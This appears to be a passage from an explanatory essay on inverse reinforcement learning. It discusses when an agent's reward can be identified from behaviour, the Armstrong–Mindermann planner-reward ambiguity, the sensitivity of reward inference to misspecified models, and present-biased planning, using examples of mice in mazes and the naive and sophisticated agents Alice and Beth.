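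Most sequences of policies fit no fixed reward, so data can refute the assumption that the reward is fixed. If the run has a known length, this assumption can also be enough to identify the reward. A mouse with one move left considers only that move, while a mouse with two left also considers where the first will take it. Comparing their behaviour helps identify the reward in the same way as comparing behaviour under two discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that a fixed reward is determined up to a constant if the possible routes from the start are varied enough and the observer knows the value of the final state. On the grid, four moves are enough for a mouse that starts at the bottom middle, because it can reach every square in three moves and can also stay where it is.

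If the reward can change only within limits, the conclusion depends on those limits. Suppose the gap in the first story follows a random walk over 100 choices. With a typical step of 0.01, it would move by about 0.1, and the observed rise of 1.79 would be almost impossible. With a typical step of 0.2, it would move by about 2, and the rise would be unremarkable. An analyst who also lets $\alpha$ vary can therefore reach either story by changing the assumed step size.

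If an agent has a few recurring intentions, every stretch of its behaviour must match one of a few policies, so a slow slide through many intermediate policies is evidence against the model. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach for runs of fixed length. It gives a fast algorithm that finds the sequence of rewards with the fewest switches, and another method that builds changing rewards from a small set of shared features. Preferring the fewest switches is a sensible tie-breaker, but it can be wrong. If a mouse's goal changes near the end of a run, and an approaching deadline alone would have produced the same behaviour, the algorithm will find no change.

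A learning rule is the strictest of these restrictions when the record includes outcomes, because it predicts how behaviour should change after each outcome. If A keeps turning out badly and the agent picks it more often, that is evidence against the learning rule. In the liver transplant data the outcomes are unseen, so the Bayesian method could explain almost any shift by assuming that they were good, and the data test the rule only weakly.

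### Bad planning or strange wants

The formulations so far assume that the agent chooses sensibly, apart from some noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Without assumptions about the planner, even an observer who knows the environment and the agent's whole policy cannot rule out any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the same policy.

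The natural reply is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and show that this doesn't help. Take a mouse that walks to the food. These descriptions all fit:

- It wants nothing and moves by fixed habit.
- On each square it wants to make exactly the move it makes, and it never looks further ahead.
- It hates each of those moves and always picks what it hates most.

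A short program can compute the mouse's policy from the simplest pair that fits the mouse, and a few more lines can turn that policy into any of the three descriptions, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair. Likewise, if "likes food and plans well" fits, so does "hates food and plans to get as much of what it hates as possible", which adds only two minus signs. The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is longer than the silly ones, because it has to include all the details of human bias.

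Unlike with discount factors, observing behaviour in new environments doesn't help here. A mouse that hates food but plans perfectly to get what it hates will go to the food in every maze, just as a mouse that likes food would. Telling the two apart requires assumptions that don't come from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think people must share some of them because people so often agree about what others want.

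If we add only the assumption that agents do better than chance by their own standards, we can exclude the mouse that hates food and the mouse that wants nothing. We can't exclude the mouse that wants to make exactly the moves it makes, because it always gets what it wants. To exclude that mouse, we also have to assume that rewards attach to outcomes such as food and not to the moves themselves. Most analysts make this assumption without stating it when they choose their features.

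Both assumptions are mild, so the theorem is no reason to give up on inferring rewards. But they rule out only the absurd cases, and we still can't tell a doctor who trusts a test too much from one who accepts weak evidence. Jarrett and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fixing the reward in advance.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies an observer with unlimited data who fits one model of choice to an agent that follows another. The paper assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

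Some errors in the observer's model of the agent are harmless. If the agent follows a Boltzmann policy and the observer assumes the wrong $\alpha$, the fitted reward still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales it. If the agent merely picks the best action more often than any other, and tries every action sometimes, a Boltzmann model still identifies the optimal policies. No error is harmless if the observer assumes that the agent is strictly optimal.

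A wrong discount factor is worse. Suppose the mouse wants food and has a $\gamma$ of 0.90, while the observer assumes 0.91 and finds that something close to the food reward fits. Under the observer's assumption, adding $0.91\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each move from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged for any function $\Phi$. Suppose $\Phi$ is 1,000 on the water square and zero elsewhere. For the real mouse, the added terms no longer cancel, and each step that ends on the water square is worth an extra $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, while food is worth 1. The observer therefore cannot tell the food reward from one that would send the real mouse to the water.

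A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that it would give one. They prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they measure the distance between rewards after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, no bound below 0.5 on this distance can hold for every reward.

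They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. For example, an agent that values A 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25 per cent of the time, and one that values B 0.01 more than A picks A 49.75 per cent of the time.

These results are worst cases that depend on unusual rewards. The first requires a reward with enormous terms that almost cancel, which cannot occur in a model with one weight for food and one for water. The second concerns agents that are close to indifferent. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these results, as long as the true reward is still included. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also cite experiments in which a wrong model of choice caused large errors in the reward, though these errors shrank as the model improved.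 These experiments are more encouraging than the theorems, but they offer little reassurance when an observer treats a learner as an expert, because that mistake left the true reward almost undetected in the simulations described earlier.

An algorithm will return a reward even when its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. It removes the ambiguity about $v$ by normalizing the reward, for instance by fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. This makes the reward unique, but how good it is depends on the normalization chosen.

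### Plans that reverse themselves

A fifth explanation fits many records that seem to show changing preferences: the agent's wants are fixed, but it weighs the near future too heavily. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which it values at $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because it values them at $3.44 and $3.23. Once the thirtieth day comes, it prefers the $100.

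In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café and passes a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the doughnut is worth 4 to her and the café, one step further on, is worth 6, and she discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to it. Three steps before the shop, the doughnut counts as 4/4 = 1 and the café as 6/5 = 1.2, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts as 4 and the café as 3, so she goes into the shop. A model with switching intentions would divide her walk into "café" and "doughnut" stretches, although her values never changed.

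Alice is naive, meaning she expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she predicts the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. In the model, the two differ only in the delay they use when predicting their own later choices. Alice keeps counting the delay from today, while Beth resets it to zero at each step.

A sophisticated agent's behaviour may also not reveal its bias. Suppose a chore takes 4 units of effort on Thursday, 6 on Friday and 9 on Saturday, and effort always feels twice as large on the day itself. A naive agent plans to do the chore on Friday, then puts it off until Saturday. A sophisticated agent foresees this delay and does the chore on Thursday, exactly as an unbiased agent would. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) analyses tasks of this kind.

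Evans and colleagues infer tastes, beliefs and biases together. In one test, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, on the long route. Under a model without time inconsistency, the agent appeared to prefer doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. The judges' split is too close to even to show much, and they may be wrong about what someone wants. The other experiments are more informative. When people had already seen the agent go to the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation of its detour. Without that history, they more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing about a nearer doughnut shop, or a simple preference for the shop it chose. The model's ranking changed similarly, so even two earlier trips can help to distinguish these explanations.

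### Evidence that would separate the stories

The four stories about A and B make different predictions once the observer can do more than count choices. Suppose that a unit of money is worth one unit of reward throughout, and that both types of agent in the fourth story have $\alpha = 1$.

| Story | Payment for taking B that makes the choice even, month 1 and month 2 | Chance that one agent picks A twice running in month 1 | Share picking A in month 1 if told what both options are worth |
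|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A more | 0.41, then 2.20 | 36% | 60% |
| Less erratic | 1.00, then 1.00 | 36% | 60% |
| Learned | 0.41, then 2.20 | 36% | 90% |
| Two types | 1.36, then 2.82 | 53.5% | 60% |

No two rows are the same, so the three tests together would tell the assumptions apart. Each test requires a further assumption. The payment test fails if the agent cares less about money as it gets richer. Repeated choices reveal types only if agents keep their type from one choice to the next. The test in which the observer tells the agent something works only if the agent believes it.

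Testing for temptation requires a different intervention. If someone closes the doughnut shop and Alice walks on to the café, the shop's nearness probably caused her detour. A sophisticated agent would accept an offer to commit in advance, but so might someone who foresees a real change of taste and wants to prevent it, so the offer is not a decisive test.

Existing records seldom include such tests. The maze recordings come close, but only the thirsty mice had a water port, so the two groups differed in their environment as well as in what they wanted. At Lake Como, the floods are observed outcomes, so an analyst could check whether releases changed after each one. But any change may have come from the operator expecting floods more or dreading them more. Records of the forecasts the operator saw would help to separate these two explanations.

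People, unlike mice, can also give reasons for their choices. "I found out that A lasts longer" suggests learning, and the clinician's comment on the purpose of MRI scans raised a possibility that no fitted policy had suggested. These reasons are still only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

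When no further evidence is available, an analyst can report every explanation that fits the behaviour. *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, 2024) describes a formal version of this approach, which computes the set of all rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour and postpones the choice among them. Each set assumes one model of the agent, so the analyst would have to compute separate sets for an agent that learns, one that drifts and one that gives in to temptation. The analyst can then draw any conclusion that holds under all three models, such as that the agent now usually takes A, without choosing a model.
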